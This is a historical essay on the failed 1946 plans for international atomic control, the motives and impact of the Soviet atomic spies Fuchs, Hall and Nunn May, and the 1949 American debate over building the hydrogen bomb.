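The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed taking all dangerous atomic work away from national governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that turned them into bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could do all other atomic work.

The consultants defined an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning it into a weapon. Small research reactors and medical and scientific work with radioactive tracers were clearly safe, while large power reactors were a marginal case. The consultants would let countries run power reactors under licence on fuel from the Authority, as long as the design left no room for fresh uranium or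 thorium that the reactor could turn into new bomb material. Because the Authority had to make that fuel first, its own plants would produce about half of all atomic power.

Under the Authority, the activity itself would be the offence, so inspectors would not have to prove a forbidden purpose, which the ban-and-inspect scheme required. If any government opened a uranium mine, that would be a "red light", whatever it said the uranium was for. The Authority's staff would also learn a good deal by working in many countries. If they suspected something in a place they had no right to enter, they could take their evidence to an international court and ask for access.

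The plan depended on uranium being scarce enough to control. This was a fair assumption in 1946, since no other natural material can sustain a chain reaction and geologists knew of only a few rich deposits. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, notes that by the 1950s uranium had proved more plentiful, which made controlling the mines unworkable.

Another assumption, weak from the start, was Oppenheimer's suggestion that the Authority could "denature" the fuel it leased out by mixing in another isotope of the same element. The added isotope would spoil the fuel for bombs, and chemists could not remove it. This is partly right for uranium, because fuel with enough uranium-238 cannot explode until someone enriches it again. But the impurity in reactor plutonium, which had forced Los Alamos to develop implosion, makes a bomb harder to design but not impossible. The consultants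 admitted that a country could remove the added material with a large effort. Groves and several scientists attacked the idea within weeks, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the planners could plausibly have foreseen the problem. Denaturing was Oppenheimer's own specialist contribution, and the other four consultants were in no position to question it.

### How a seizure would give warning

The consultants wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among the powers, because they did not expect it to defend them against the country they stood in. If one government seized those on its territory, everyone would see it at once, and the other governments could seize those on theirs. The first country would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war, and its rivals could spend that time doing the same, so its lead would be only the time they took to react.

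The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan in June 1946, in a speech printed as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He said that a country might make a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. Designing a bomb and making its non-nuclear parts would be the easiest steps to hide, because they take far less space than separating uranium. The plan therefore gave good warning of an open break, but much less if the country had prepared well. Even several months' notice, though, was more than any country would have in an uncontrolled arms race.

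The consultants also wrote that when the plan was in full operation there would "no longer be secrets about atomic energy", as Bohr had hoped.

### What Baruch changed

Truman had chosen Baruch in March 1946 to represent the United States on the new United Nations commission, mainly because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he chose friends who knew little about the subject as his advisers. He presented his version of the report's plan on 14 June. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a plan that reversed Baruch's order by banning atomic weapons before setting up controls.

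| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First practical step | Authority surveys and takes over uranium and thorium | Much the same | All countries ban the bomb |
| American bombs | United States gives them up at a stage still to be negotiated | United States stops production and disposes of them once control is working | United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
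| Dangerous plants | Authority owns and runs them | Authority owns or manages them | Governments keep them |
| Violations | Other countries get a warning and decide what to do | Treaty fixes penalties, and no power can veto them | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws; the Security Council veto stays |

Historians often treat Baruch's changes as a sharp break from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Summerscales contrasts the report's trust-based regulation with Baruch's reliance on enforcement. Zaidi and Dafoe say Baruch handed mining to private industry. They say he also gave the United States a hidden veto, because the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium while the Americans could still back out.

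The two American plans were much closer on the order of events, though, than this suggests. The consultants had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first task and let the United States keep making bombs in the meantime. They also planned for bad faith, assuring American readers that if the scheme collapsed during the transition, their country would "at all times be in a favorable position". Baruch told the commission that the Authority should bring uranium under its "dominion" but left the precise arrangement for mining open.

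Baruch's real addition was a demand for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, which he said none of the five permanent members of the Security Council should be able to veto. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, thought this pointless. Wallace argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the other countries would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, and no veto could stop them. His argument was partly conceded in the proposals that came to a vote in December. Under them, according to a news report reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* (1946), a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence. The demand therefore gained the United States very little, and it gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to object. But Baruch had stressed it so much in public that he could not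 drop it.

Gromyko's plan had a larger gap. OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history page, explains that he wanted governments to consider enforcement only after the ban took effect. He rejected Baruch's proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote to Beria and Foreign Minister Molotov in October that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Molotov proposed adding international inspection to the Soviet programme, and Stalin approved. The cables are in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Skobeltsyn also thought that any control agency would in practice be American, so he was not a neutral expert. Like Oppenheimer, he was using his knowledge to improve his own government's proposal.

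### Who would have carried the risk

While the talks lasted, the Americans would have taken most of the risk, because they would have had to reveal some secret theory so that other delegations could judge the plan. Acheson's committee estimated that this might save up to a year for a country that could build a bomb within five years. That was a modest concession, given how much the government had already published about the project.

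Once the Authority started work, the Soviet Union would have been more exposed. Foreign geologists would have mapped its uranium and travelled through a country that Stalin kept closed, while American factories were still making bombs. Wallace wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. The survey could also have identified targets for American bombers. Soviet leaders had some reason to worry, since several American generals favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

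As the Authority built plants in other countries, the United States would have given up its monopoly for a balance in which several countries could make bombs within about a year if the agreement broke down. In the last stage, it would also have given up its existing bombs. But the Soviet government would then have had to believe that the Americans had hidden none, because a survey of mines cannot find a finished bomb.

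The sequence Gromyko proposed put nearly all of the early risk on the United States, which would have had to destroy its weapons within three months, before any inspectors were at work in the Soviet Union. Giving up the weapons was a smaller sacrifice than almost anyone realised, because the United States had only about seven at the end of 1946. It mattered more whether the United States could go on producing them and whether a secret Soviet project would stop.

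Changing the order of the stages could shift the risk between the United States and the Soviet Union but could not remove it, because only the United States had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe add that no timetable would have solved the problem of inspection. If inspections were thorough enough to reassure the Americans, the Americans would also have learned from them where to attack, and Stalin would have seen them as a threat to his rule.

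### The vote and the reasons for failure

According to Gosling, neither side changed its position in the six months after Baruch's speech, and the vote on his proposals came on 31 December 1946. Ten countries supported them, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council, but the Wilson Center places it in the Atomic Energy Commission, which must be right because the Commission had twelve members and the Council only eleven. The proposals still needed the approval of the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so they went no further.

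A more tactful negotiator than Baruch might have kept the talks going, but he would still have had to ask Stalin to open the country first. Baruch is the easiest person to blame because, as Summerscales writes, the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and rejected his version at once. But *Pravda*'s first detailed attack on his plan concentrated on its stages, asking why the United States could go on making bombs for so long, and the same question applied to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

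The American government had also lost interest. By the middle of 1946 Truman had decided that concessions would not restrain the Soviet Union, and his officials kept negotiating largely for propaganda. Baruch's team preferred no agreement to a weaker one because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. The armed forces were shrinking, and planners saw the bomb as the main way to hold back a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

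Stalin's refusal is the most important explanation. His crash programme to build a bomb was already ten months old when Baruch spoke. The cables show that he and Molotov worded Soviet resolutions with great care, but the Wilson Center warns against reading this as a wish for agreement. The two men also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its atomic monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

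Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to make the campaign fail. They think better policymaking would not have helped, and that agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union. They acknowledge that this is a single case and that the Soviet side is thinly documented.

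They are almost certainly right about 1946, but the causes were more closely connected than their wording suggests. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Each leader's refusal gave the other a good reason to refuse, and by the summer of 1946 both had been acting for months on the expectation that the other would. The evidence for their view is much weaker for the period before Hiroshima, when Bohr wanted to approach Stalin and neither government had settled its policy.

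### Where the scientists' influence ended

Scientists had more influence on the American proposal than on the use of the bomb. People who understood the technology came up with both control through uranium and an agency with its own laboratories, and Baruch kept both ideas. Scientists had also predicted how long the American nuclear monopoly would last far more accurately than Groves had.

The consultants left the timetable to politicians. They wrote that the order and timing of the stages might decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. This was true in a sense, and leaving the timetable out let five people who had begun far apart agree in seven weeks. But their report therefore did not address how much each country had to give up before it could trust the other, the question on which the negotiations broke down. A different timetable would probably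 not have won Stalin over. Still, if the consultants had worked through the plan from Moscow's side, they might have noticed that the Soviets would object most to the favourable position it promised the United States.

The scientists were unhappy when Truman appointed Baruch, but they had no effective response because nobody in the president's inner circle spoke for them. Oppenheimer was the obvious candidate, but he had made a bad impression on Truman in October 1945 by saying that he had blood on his own hands. Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist".

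By mid-1947 Oppenheimer had given up on the talks, and he went to see Baruch's successor to ask that the United States withdraw. In January 1948 he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Soviet non-cooperation was "a most essential part of a true answer" to why the effort had failed, but that Americans should also look for lessons in their own conduct. According to Summerscales, he criticized the United States for relying on United Nations committees instead of going directly to the Soviet leadership, and for urging openness while guarding its own secrets.

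## Scientists who passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union

While Bohr was asking Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb, a few scientists on the project were already giving the Soviet Union far more information than Bohr proposed to share. The best known are Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and Alan Nunn May. Historians usually rank Fuchs or Hall as the most important atomic spy, according to *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (Klehr and Haynes, 2023). Nunn May knew less about the bomb, but he was arrested in March 1946, while other scientists were campaigning for international control.

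### What the three men passed on

Fuchs was a German communist who had fled the Nazis and become known in Britain as a theoretical physicist. Peierls brought him into secret war work in Birmingham. According to The National Archives, he offered his services to the Soviet Union in 1942. He then worked on uranium separation in New York and on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos. After the war he headed theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory. In November 1947 he returned to Washington with a British delegation to discuss how the wartime allies should declassify their research.

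Hall was an American prodigy who went from Harvard to Los Alamos at 18. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Theodore Hall* describes how he went to the Communist Party's office to look for a contact while on leave in New York in October 1944. He eventually met Sergei Kurnakov, a military journalist who worked for Soviet intelligence, and gave him a report on the principle of implosion and the scientists at Los Alamos. Hall's first report probably reached Moscow before anything Fuchs sent from there, according to The Independent's *Obituary*.

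Nunn May, a British physicist, worked on reactors in Canada, at the edge of the Manhattan Project. He said almost nothing about his spying until three weeks before he died, when he dictated a statement. The Independent's *Alan Nunn May* (2003) describes that statement. He had access to a library of secret reports, many of them American, and borrowed reports for a Soviet agent, who had them copied in Ottawa and brought them back.

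| | Fuchs | Hall | Nunn May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Theoretical physicist in New York, Los Alamos and Harwell | Junior physicist at Los Alamos | Senior physicist on the Anglo-Canadian reactor project |
| Material | Uranium separation, the plutonium bomb, British post-war work | The plutonium bomb | Reactor research, small samples of processed uranium |
| Period | 1942 to early 1949 | From October 1944 | 1942, then the last year of the war until after Hiroshima |
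| Recipient | Soviet civilian and military intelligence, through couriers | Soviet civilian intelligence, through Kurnakov | Soviet military intelligence |
| Legal outcome | 14 years in prison (1950), release in 1959 | FBI questioning in 1951, no charge | 10 years in prison (1946), release in 1952 |

The punishments did not match the damage, and some of these men escaped prosecution because officials wanted to protect secrets. American codebreakers had identified Hall by 1950 from a Soviet telegram of November 1944, but officials would not reveal in court that they could read such messages. (Moscow already knew, partly through the British spy Kim Philby.) Decoded telegrams also led investigators to Fuchs, whose conviction rested entirely on his confession. Klehr and Haynes describe the earlier case of Clarence Hiskey, a Met Lab chemist whom Army investigators saw meeting a Soviet intelligence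 officer in 1944. The investigators feared that a trial would draw attention to the bomb project, so they called him up for military service and sent him to a base near the Arctic Circle.

### Allegiance, fear of a monopoly and duty to humanity

Fuchs acted out of allegiance. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by congressional staff, reprints the part of his confession that prosecutors read in court. In it, he said he had "complete confidence in Russian policy" and "no hesitation in giving all the information I had". He believed the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to death. He did not mention an American monopoly on the bomb, and he had little reason to expect one in 1942, when the Manhattan Project had barely begun.

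The way Fuchs stopped also suggests that he had spied out of allegiance to the Soviet Union. At Harwell he came to disapprove of much that the Soviet government did. He became selective about what he passed on, and he handed over his last material in February or March 1949, according to The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*. The United States still had its monopoly on the bomb, so someone spying to end it would have had as much reason as ever to continue. Fuchs stopped because he had lost confidence in the Soviet Union. He called passing on the principle of the plutonium bomb "the worst I have done", and said he had been wrong to disregard "certain standards of moral behavior". His doubts were probably real, because he had stopped spying months before anyone accused him, although he had reason to sound sorry when facing prison and he moved to East Germany after his release.

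Hall gave fear of an American monopoly as his motive. The Spokesman-Review's *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years* prints part of a statement he wrote for two journalists, whose book on him came out in 1997. He wrote that in 1944 he was "worried about the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons", particularly if a depression followed the war. He thought a depression might bring a fascist government to power in the United States. He admitted that he had been "immature, inexperienced and far too sure of myself" and mistaken about "the nature of the Soviet state", but he still thought that "brash youth had the right end of the stick".

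The timing fits this explanation better than it does for Fuchs, because by October 1944 Germany was losing and the American project was well advanced. But Hall wrote the statement half a century later, to explain himself after his exposure. The other evidence points partly to communism. He had belonged to a society of communist sympathisers at Harvard, and he and his wife later joined the party. Information about his colleagues would also have helped Soviet recruiters more than it helped the balance of power. However, the journalist David Lindorff, interviewed in ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer*, says that Hall and Saville Sax, his Harvard room-mate and courier, discussed giving the secret to Britain or France and decided that only the Soviet Union could hold the United States back. Someone loyal only to Moscow would not have needed to consider other countries. But Lindorff wrote a book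 in Hall's defence, and the story presumably comes from Hall and Sax themselves.

Of these scientists, Nunn May claimed most directly to have acted for humanity. In his brief confession of 1946 he called the affair extremely painful and said he had thought it "a contribution I could make to the safety of mankind". His deathbed statement partly supports this. He first approached Soviet intelligence in 1942, after reading a secret American report that Germany might be able to spread radioactive poison over a large area. The report was wrong, but he believed that the Russians were in even greater danger than the West, and warning them was humane. In the last year of the war, a Soviet agent approached him in Canada and asked about the bomb. He thought "that they ought to be informed", and provided all he could. This went well beyond warning a potential victim, since he handed over samples of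 uranium and kept supplying documents after Hiroshima, when the whole world knew about the bomb.

The historian Eric Hobsbawm, a fellow communist who knew Nunn May, wrote in the London Review of Books that Nunn May never regretted informing the Russians, but came to regret working on the bomb at all and thought he should have refused, as Rotblat had. This is a friend's recollection, but it is easier to believe because it doesn't flatter Nunn May. Rotblat left Los Alamos within weeks of Hall's first report and passed no secrets to anyone.

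A Canadian royal commission concluded in 1946 that communist membership or sympathy was "the primary force" behind the spying. The congressional staff agreed and treated other reasons, including the tradition that scientists freely exchange ideas, as excuses. This explanation is too simple, since a communist of the 1940s could sincerely believe that helping the Soviet Union was the best way to help everyone. Groves reasoned similarly when he told Compton that no agency could do more for mankind than the United States. Both cosmopolitan arguments depend on a judgement about one government, and Hall admitted that he had misjudged the Soviet Union. Judging by the record, Hall has a fair claim to a cosmopolitan motive, mixed with communist sympathies. Nunn May has a good claim to one for the 1942 warning but a weak claim for what he did afterwards, and Fuchs barely claimed such a motive.

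### How much time the spies saved

Most estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet project fall between six months and two years. Groves and Oppenheimer each thought Fuchs might have advanced it by a year. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, put Fuchs's effect at one to two years, as *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* reported in November 1950. Congressional staff estimated that four suspects together saved the project at least 18 months. David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet bomb, believes stolen secrets saved "months or even years", according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). William Laurence of the *New York Times* guessed that Fuchs alone saved three to ten years, which is hard to reconcile with what historians have learned since.

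All of these estimates depend on what Soviet physicists would have done without help, which nobody can observe. The congressional staff reached theirs by asking how far ahead the American project would have been if it had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945. This assumes that the Soviet Union could have used the information as quickly as the United States. Holloway works from Soviet documents and interviews, so he can identify which problems the intelligence solved. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview, he singles out the impurity that made plutonium explode too early, which Soviet physicists did not know about because they had no plutonium to test. The physicists also copied the American design for their first bomb because they were under pressure to build one quickly.

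But a bomb needs both a design and material. If the plutonium is ready at time *M* and the design at time *D*, the earliest possible date for a bomb is the later of the two,

*T* = max(*M*, *D*).

A stolen design speeds up a bomb only if the designers would otherwise have finished after the plutonium was ready. The Soviet Union took a long time to get the material. In August 1945 the government did not know where it would find enough uranium. Soviet physicists searching Germany had found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Groves credited Fuchs with saving the Soviets the same amount of time. The first reactor built to make plutonium then had to close for a year. Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947. Spies also helped with the material, since Fuchs knew a great deal about uranium separation and Nunn May about reactors,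 but the Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

Kurchatov wrote that espionage had allowed his team "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". He could not tell most of the team about it, so many assumed that another Soviet group had done the work, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. In the 1990s, when former intelligence officers claimed the credit for the bomb, the scientists published secret records to show what they had done themselves. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* reports that they admitted the intelligence had spared them false trails but pointed out that it had left many questions open. Their claim had merit, since Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated a critical mass of 10 kilograms in 1941, before any espionage could have helped them.

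The American decision to use the bomb probably did more to speed up the Soviet bomb project than any spy did. The British MAUD report reached Moscow through a spy in London in October 1941, but nobody acted on it, partly because Beria suspected a trick. In May 1945, when they already had material from Los Alamos, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people.

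The estimates also make it hard to blame spies for the American surprise in 1949. Groves had forecast that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, and the one year he thought Fuchs had saved them explains very little of that error. The CIA, which in 1946 expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, came much closer, as did the Franck committee.

### Did ending the monopoly make the world safer?

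Lindorff argues that Hall and Fuchs may have saved the world. By his account, American planners wanted about 400 bombs, enough to destroy the Soviet Union as an industrial society before it could strike back, and expected to have them by 1950. The Soviet bomb of 1949, he argues, made such an attack too dangerous. Chadwick, the former leader of the British team, reportedly did not support what Nunn May had done but thought it might have spared the next generation an atomic war, adding, "None of us can know." In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists said that some of the spies might have wanted to create a balance of terror quickly, to prevent a Western attack.

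This fear had some basis, because many American generals favoured force. But military staffs draw up plans for many wars that their governments never start, and the United States did not attack during the four years when it alone had the bomb. Holloway says that Stalin saw no immediate danger of war in the late 1940s, because the Americans were demobilising and tired of fighting, and that he expected the next great war in twenty or thirty years.

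If the usual estimates are right, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb by about 1951 without the spies, so they shortened the American monopoly by only a year or two. They could have saved the world only if the Soviet test of August 1949 prevented an American attack during that time. The American stockpile was becoming large then, so the possibility deserves some weight. But the earlier test also created dangers. It hastened the American decision to develop a hydrogen bomb, and it may have made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950. I would not put much confidence in any estimate of whether the earlier test did more good than harm, and neither Hall nor Fuchs could have made a sound one in 1944.

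These scientists also helped give the bomb to Stalin. Holloway writes that every Soviet atomic plant had a resident official known as Beria's representative. One of these officials told Khariton, the head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, not to worry about all the letters denouncing him, because the official believed none of them. Scientists could sometimes decline to join the project, but objecting in public would have been dangerous. Nobody at Khariton's laboratory could have organised anything like Szilard's petition. Hall had worried about what a fascist government in America might do with the bomb, but the country he helped to get it was already a dictatorship.

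Nobody could hold the spies to account, either. The congressional staff estimated that a few hundred people in the three allied countries knew enough to give the Soviet Union information of great value. Suppose that there were 300, and that each had a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that it would be best to do so. If they judged independently, the chance that at least one would act is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

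When any one member of a group can take an irreversible step alone, the most confident member decides for everyone, however well the others have judged. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A conscientious scientist in Hall's position should therefore have wanted much stronger grounds than his own conviction, but Hall consulted only one friend. In his defence, Roosevelt and Churchill had also settled atomic policy in secret, without asking Congress or Parliament. But voters could remove their governments, while almost nobody knew what Hall had done until the 1990s.

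### Leaking to the public and leaking to one state

Leaking secrets to the public is morally different from passing them to a rival state, although Hall could not have told the public about the bomb without also telling Germany and Japan. People who reveal a policy publicly let their fellow citizens judge it, and usually have to answer for what they did. A scientist who secretly passes information to a rival state gives one foreign government an advantage, leaves his own public as ignorant as before, and decides for everyone else which government may know.

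Secrecy weakened even the balance-of-power argument for spying, because a weapon deters only an enemy who knows about it. Until 1949 many American officials believed they had years of monopoly left and planned accordingly. Hall could restrain them only if they knew how far the Soviet project had got, but he and his contacts had to keep that secret.

Publishing a bomb design would treat all countries equally, but it could be more dangerous than giving the design to one state, because it would help every government and group that wanted a bomb and no one could take it back. A scientist can defend revealing that a dangerous project exists, or what it is for, much more easily than revealing how to copy it. The same distinction is relevant to the theft and open release of AI models.

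### The cost to open internationalists

In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that exposed a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Nunn May was the only member known to have passed atomic information. British officers let him return to London, hoping he would lead them to others, but he made no contact, and police arrested him on 4 March 1946. Twelve days later, Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants finished their plan for international control.

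Spy reports from the affair helped advocates of secrecy toughen the McMahon Act that winter. The Nuclear Museum blames Nunn May for the end of atomic cooperation with Britain. He certainly made it easier to end, but many members of Congress wanted to keep the bomb American anyway. History of Rights' *Alan Nunn May* goes too far the other way when it denies any real danger that the Canadian ring revealed bomb research, since Nunn May handed over reports and samples.

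Espionage also damaged the negotiations. In February 1947 Baruch reportedly told a congressional committee that Soviet delegates at the United Nations had used phrases and asked questions that could only have come from secret information. The Americans had been asking for proof of good faith from a government that was spying on them, and scientists who called for trust now looked naive.

Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 contributed to headlines that Senator Joseph McCarthy exploited in his campaign against alleged communists, according to the History of Government blog's *What's the context?* (2020). When Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist at Harwell, secretly left for the Soviet Union that autumn, British members of Parliament demanded to know why a man with communist relatives had kept his post. The congressional staff ranked Pontecorvo as the second most damaging betrayer but conceded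 that he might have passed on nothing before he left.

Suspicion often fell on the wrong people. The British had suspected Bohr over a letter he had shown them himself, and he argued for openness to anyone in authority who would listen. Fuchs was far more discreet. Hans Bethe, his superior at Los Alamos, recalled that when colleagues discussed the international exchange of scientific information, Fuchs neither pressed for it nor held back. "He was like one of the rest of us," Bethe said. The congressional staff noted that Fuchs and Pontecorvo were both known for scrupulously obeying security rules. Public support for internationalism was poor evidence of spying, because a competent spy avoids drawing attention to his opinions. Officials still recorded such opinions, and an FBI file on Fuchs includes a journalist's second-hand report that Bethe, after joining a public statement on the hydrogen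 bomb, had said privately that he could understand why Fuchs did it.

The suspicion continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994 Pavel Sudoplatov, who had run assassinations and spy networks for Stalin, claimed in his memoirs that Oppenheimer, Fermi and Szilard had knowingly shared atomic secrets with his agents. *Time* printed extracts, and an American television news programme broadcast interviews with him. He said the physicists had believed an open exchange of information would contribute to world peace. This explanation sounded plausible because Bohr and Szilard had said similar things in public.

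The evidence for Sudoplatov's accusations was very poor. The American Institute of Physics' *Physicists Refute Charges That Icons Helped Soviets Build Nuclear Bomb* (1994) found that none of the documents in his book's appendices named any of the accused men. Sudoplatov claimed that Oppenheimer brought Fuchs to Los Alamos, but the British had chosen Fuchs. He also claimed that George Gamow gave away atomic secrets under blackmail, but Gamow never worked on the Manhattan Project. The physicist Philip Morrison, a Los Alamos veteran, studied the wartime Soviet papers and thought they looked like a jumble of whatever an agent could pick up rather than the work of an expert. Teller, who had little political sympathy with Oppenheimer or Szilard, called the accusations scandalous. Even the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service, which had inherited the files, said that the claims about the three men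 did "not correspond to reality".

Sudoplatov had personal reasons for telling the story. He had spent 15 years in prison after Beria's fall, and when he appealed to the Soviet leadership to clear his name, he cited his success with famous Western physicists. None of the men he accused was alive to answer him. Oppenheimer had already faced questions about his loyalty, and lost his security clearance in 1954 although nobody had shown that he gave the Soviet Union anything.

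## The hydrogen bomb dispute and the Oppenheimer hearing

Part of the case against Oppenheimer in 1954 concerned advice he had given in October 1949, five weeks after Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test. At the time, Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, the panel of scientists that the McMahon Act created to advise the Atomic Energy Commission. The commissioners asked the committee whether the United States should respond to the test with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super".

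### Why its power has no fixed limit

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by joining light ones. Nuclei repel each other, so they join only at extremely high temperatures, and only a fission bomb could heat enough fuel to make a weapon. The main fuel considered in 1949 was deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that makes up about one part in five thousand of ordinary hydrogen. Designers expected to also need some tritium, a rarer form that ignites more easily.

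The pieces of a fission bomb must stay below the critical mass until firing, which makes very large fission bombs hard to build. The General Advisory Committee (1949) explained that deuterium has no critical mass, so once some of it ignites, adding more makes the explosion bigger, and the only limit is what an aircraft or ship can carry.

The area destroyed grows more slowly than the energy. The radius of blast damage rises roughly with the cube root of the energy *E*, so the area *A* follows

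*A* ∝ *E*^(2/3).

A bomb with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb destroys about 20 to 100 times the area, according to the committee's figures. A thousand atomic bombs would destroy a far larger area than one hydrogen bomb with the same total energy. This is partly why the committee could not say whether the Super would be a cheaper way to destroy a given area.

### The advice of October 1949

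Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October, and none would endorse a crash programme. They gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but thought that only a full test could show whether a design worked. In the same report they asked for more bomb material and more atomic weapons for battlefield use, so they were not opposed to nuclear weapons in general.

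Oppenheimer, Conant and four others signed the majority annex. They wrote that the United States should never build the Super because the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage" and it might become a weapon of genocide. They doubted that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade. They argued that American work on the Super would not deter the Soviet Union from building its own, and that the United States could answer an attack about as well with its large stockpile of atomic bombs as with a Super. They also thought the United States could set an example of limits on war by not building the weapon.

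Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, wrote a separate annex in stronger language. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They argued that its use could not be justified by any ethical principle that gives a human being individuality and dignity "even if he happens to be a resident of an enemy country". This is a purely cosmopolitan argument. They wanted Truman to tell the world that starting such a programme was wrong, and to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop the weapon.

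Fermi and Rabi condemned the weapon more absolutely, but they seem to have made a weaker commitment to restraint. The main report says that some members wanted American restraint to depend on the Soviet response, and the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to Truman, identifies those members as Fermi and Rabi. Their annex does not state this condition, and it is hard to see how a weapon that is evil in any light becomes acceptable once a rival builds it. They may have been thinking about what a president could promise.

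The great practical advantage of their pledge over the plans of 1946 was that it needed no inspectors inside the Soviet Union. Nobody could develop the weapon without testing it, and American instruments would probably detect a test. A government could still prepare in secret until just before a test, but after the test the other side would know about the breach and could start its own work with its atomic stockpile intact.

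### The case for building it

Edward Teller had wanted a hydrogen bomb since the war. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, he now urged rapid work on one as powerful as 16 million tons of TNT. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley lobbied alongside him, and Senator McMahon, whose law had put civilians in charge of atomic energy, pressed Truman for a crash programme. The commissioners noted that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project".

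Lewis Strauss, a former banker and one of the five commissioners, argued in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that the United States must be as completely armed as any possible enemy, so it would be unwise to unilaterally renounce a weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to possess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon when the United States did not. Supporters also saw no moral difference between the Super and other weapons.

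The commissioners themselves split three to two, and their positions differed as much over how to approach Moscow as over the bomb.

| | Build the Super? | Approach to the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Committee majority | Never | None needed; American restraint serves as an example |
| Fermi and Rabi | No | Invite all nations to renounce it |
| Lilienthal and Pike | Not at this time | Announce the decision publicly |
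| Smyth | Not at this time; review the decision if talks fail | Offer new negotiations, without tying the decision to a Soviet pledge |
| Dean and Strauss | Yes, if talks fail and the Defense Department agrees | Try secret diplomacy first |

Gordon Dean favoured building the hydrogen bomb, but he also proposed warning the Kremlin about it privately and suggesting joint control, which was close to what Bohr had wanted in 1944. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist and author of the Smyth Report, said that a decision not to build it would be much easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

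The two camps disagreed most about whether it would be dangerous if only the Soviets had the hydrogen bomb. Strauss and the Joint Chiefs assumed it would be. The committee majority thought the United States would lose little by waiting, because it could already destroy Soviet cities with atomic bombs. But they gave Truman no detailed comparison of what the two stockpiles could do, and they were asking him to accept an inferiority that voters and allies would easily understand.

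### Truman's decision

Truman asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Dean Acheson, now Secretary of State, to advise him. Johnson sent Truman the Joint Chiefs' recommendation without going through the other two. According to an account on Oxford University Press's blog, Truman had already decided when the three men met him on 31 January 1950. He asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?", and Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes.

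The public announcement was low-key. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said that he had directed the Commission "to continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In his private instructions to Lilienthal, in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, Truman (1950) asked first for a finding on whether the weapon was technically feasible, and restricted further official statements about it. The informed public debate that some scientists had wanted did not take place.

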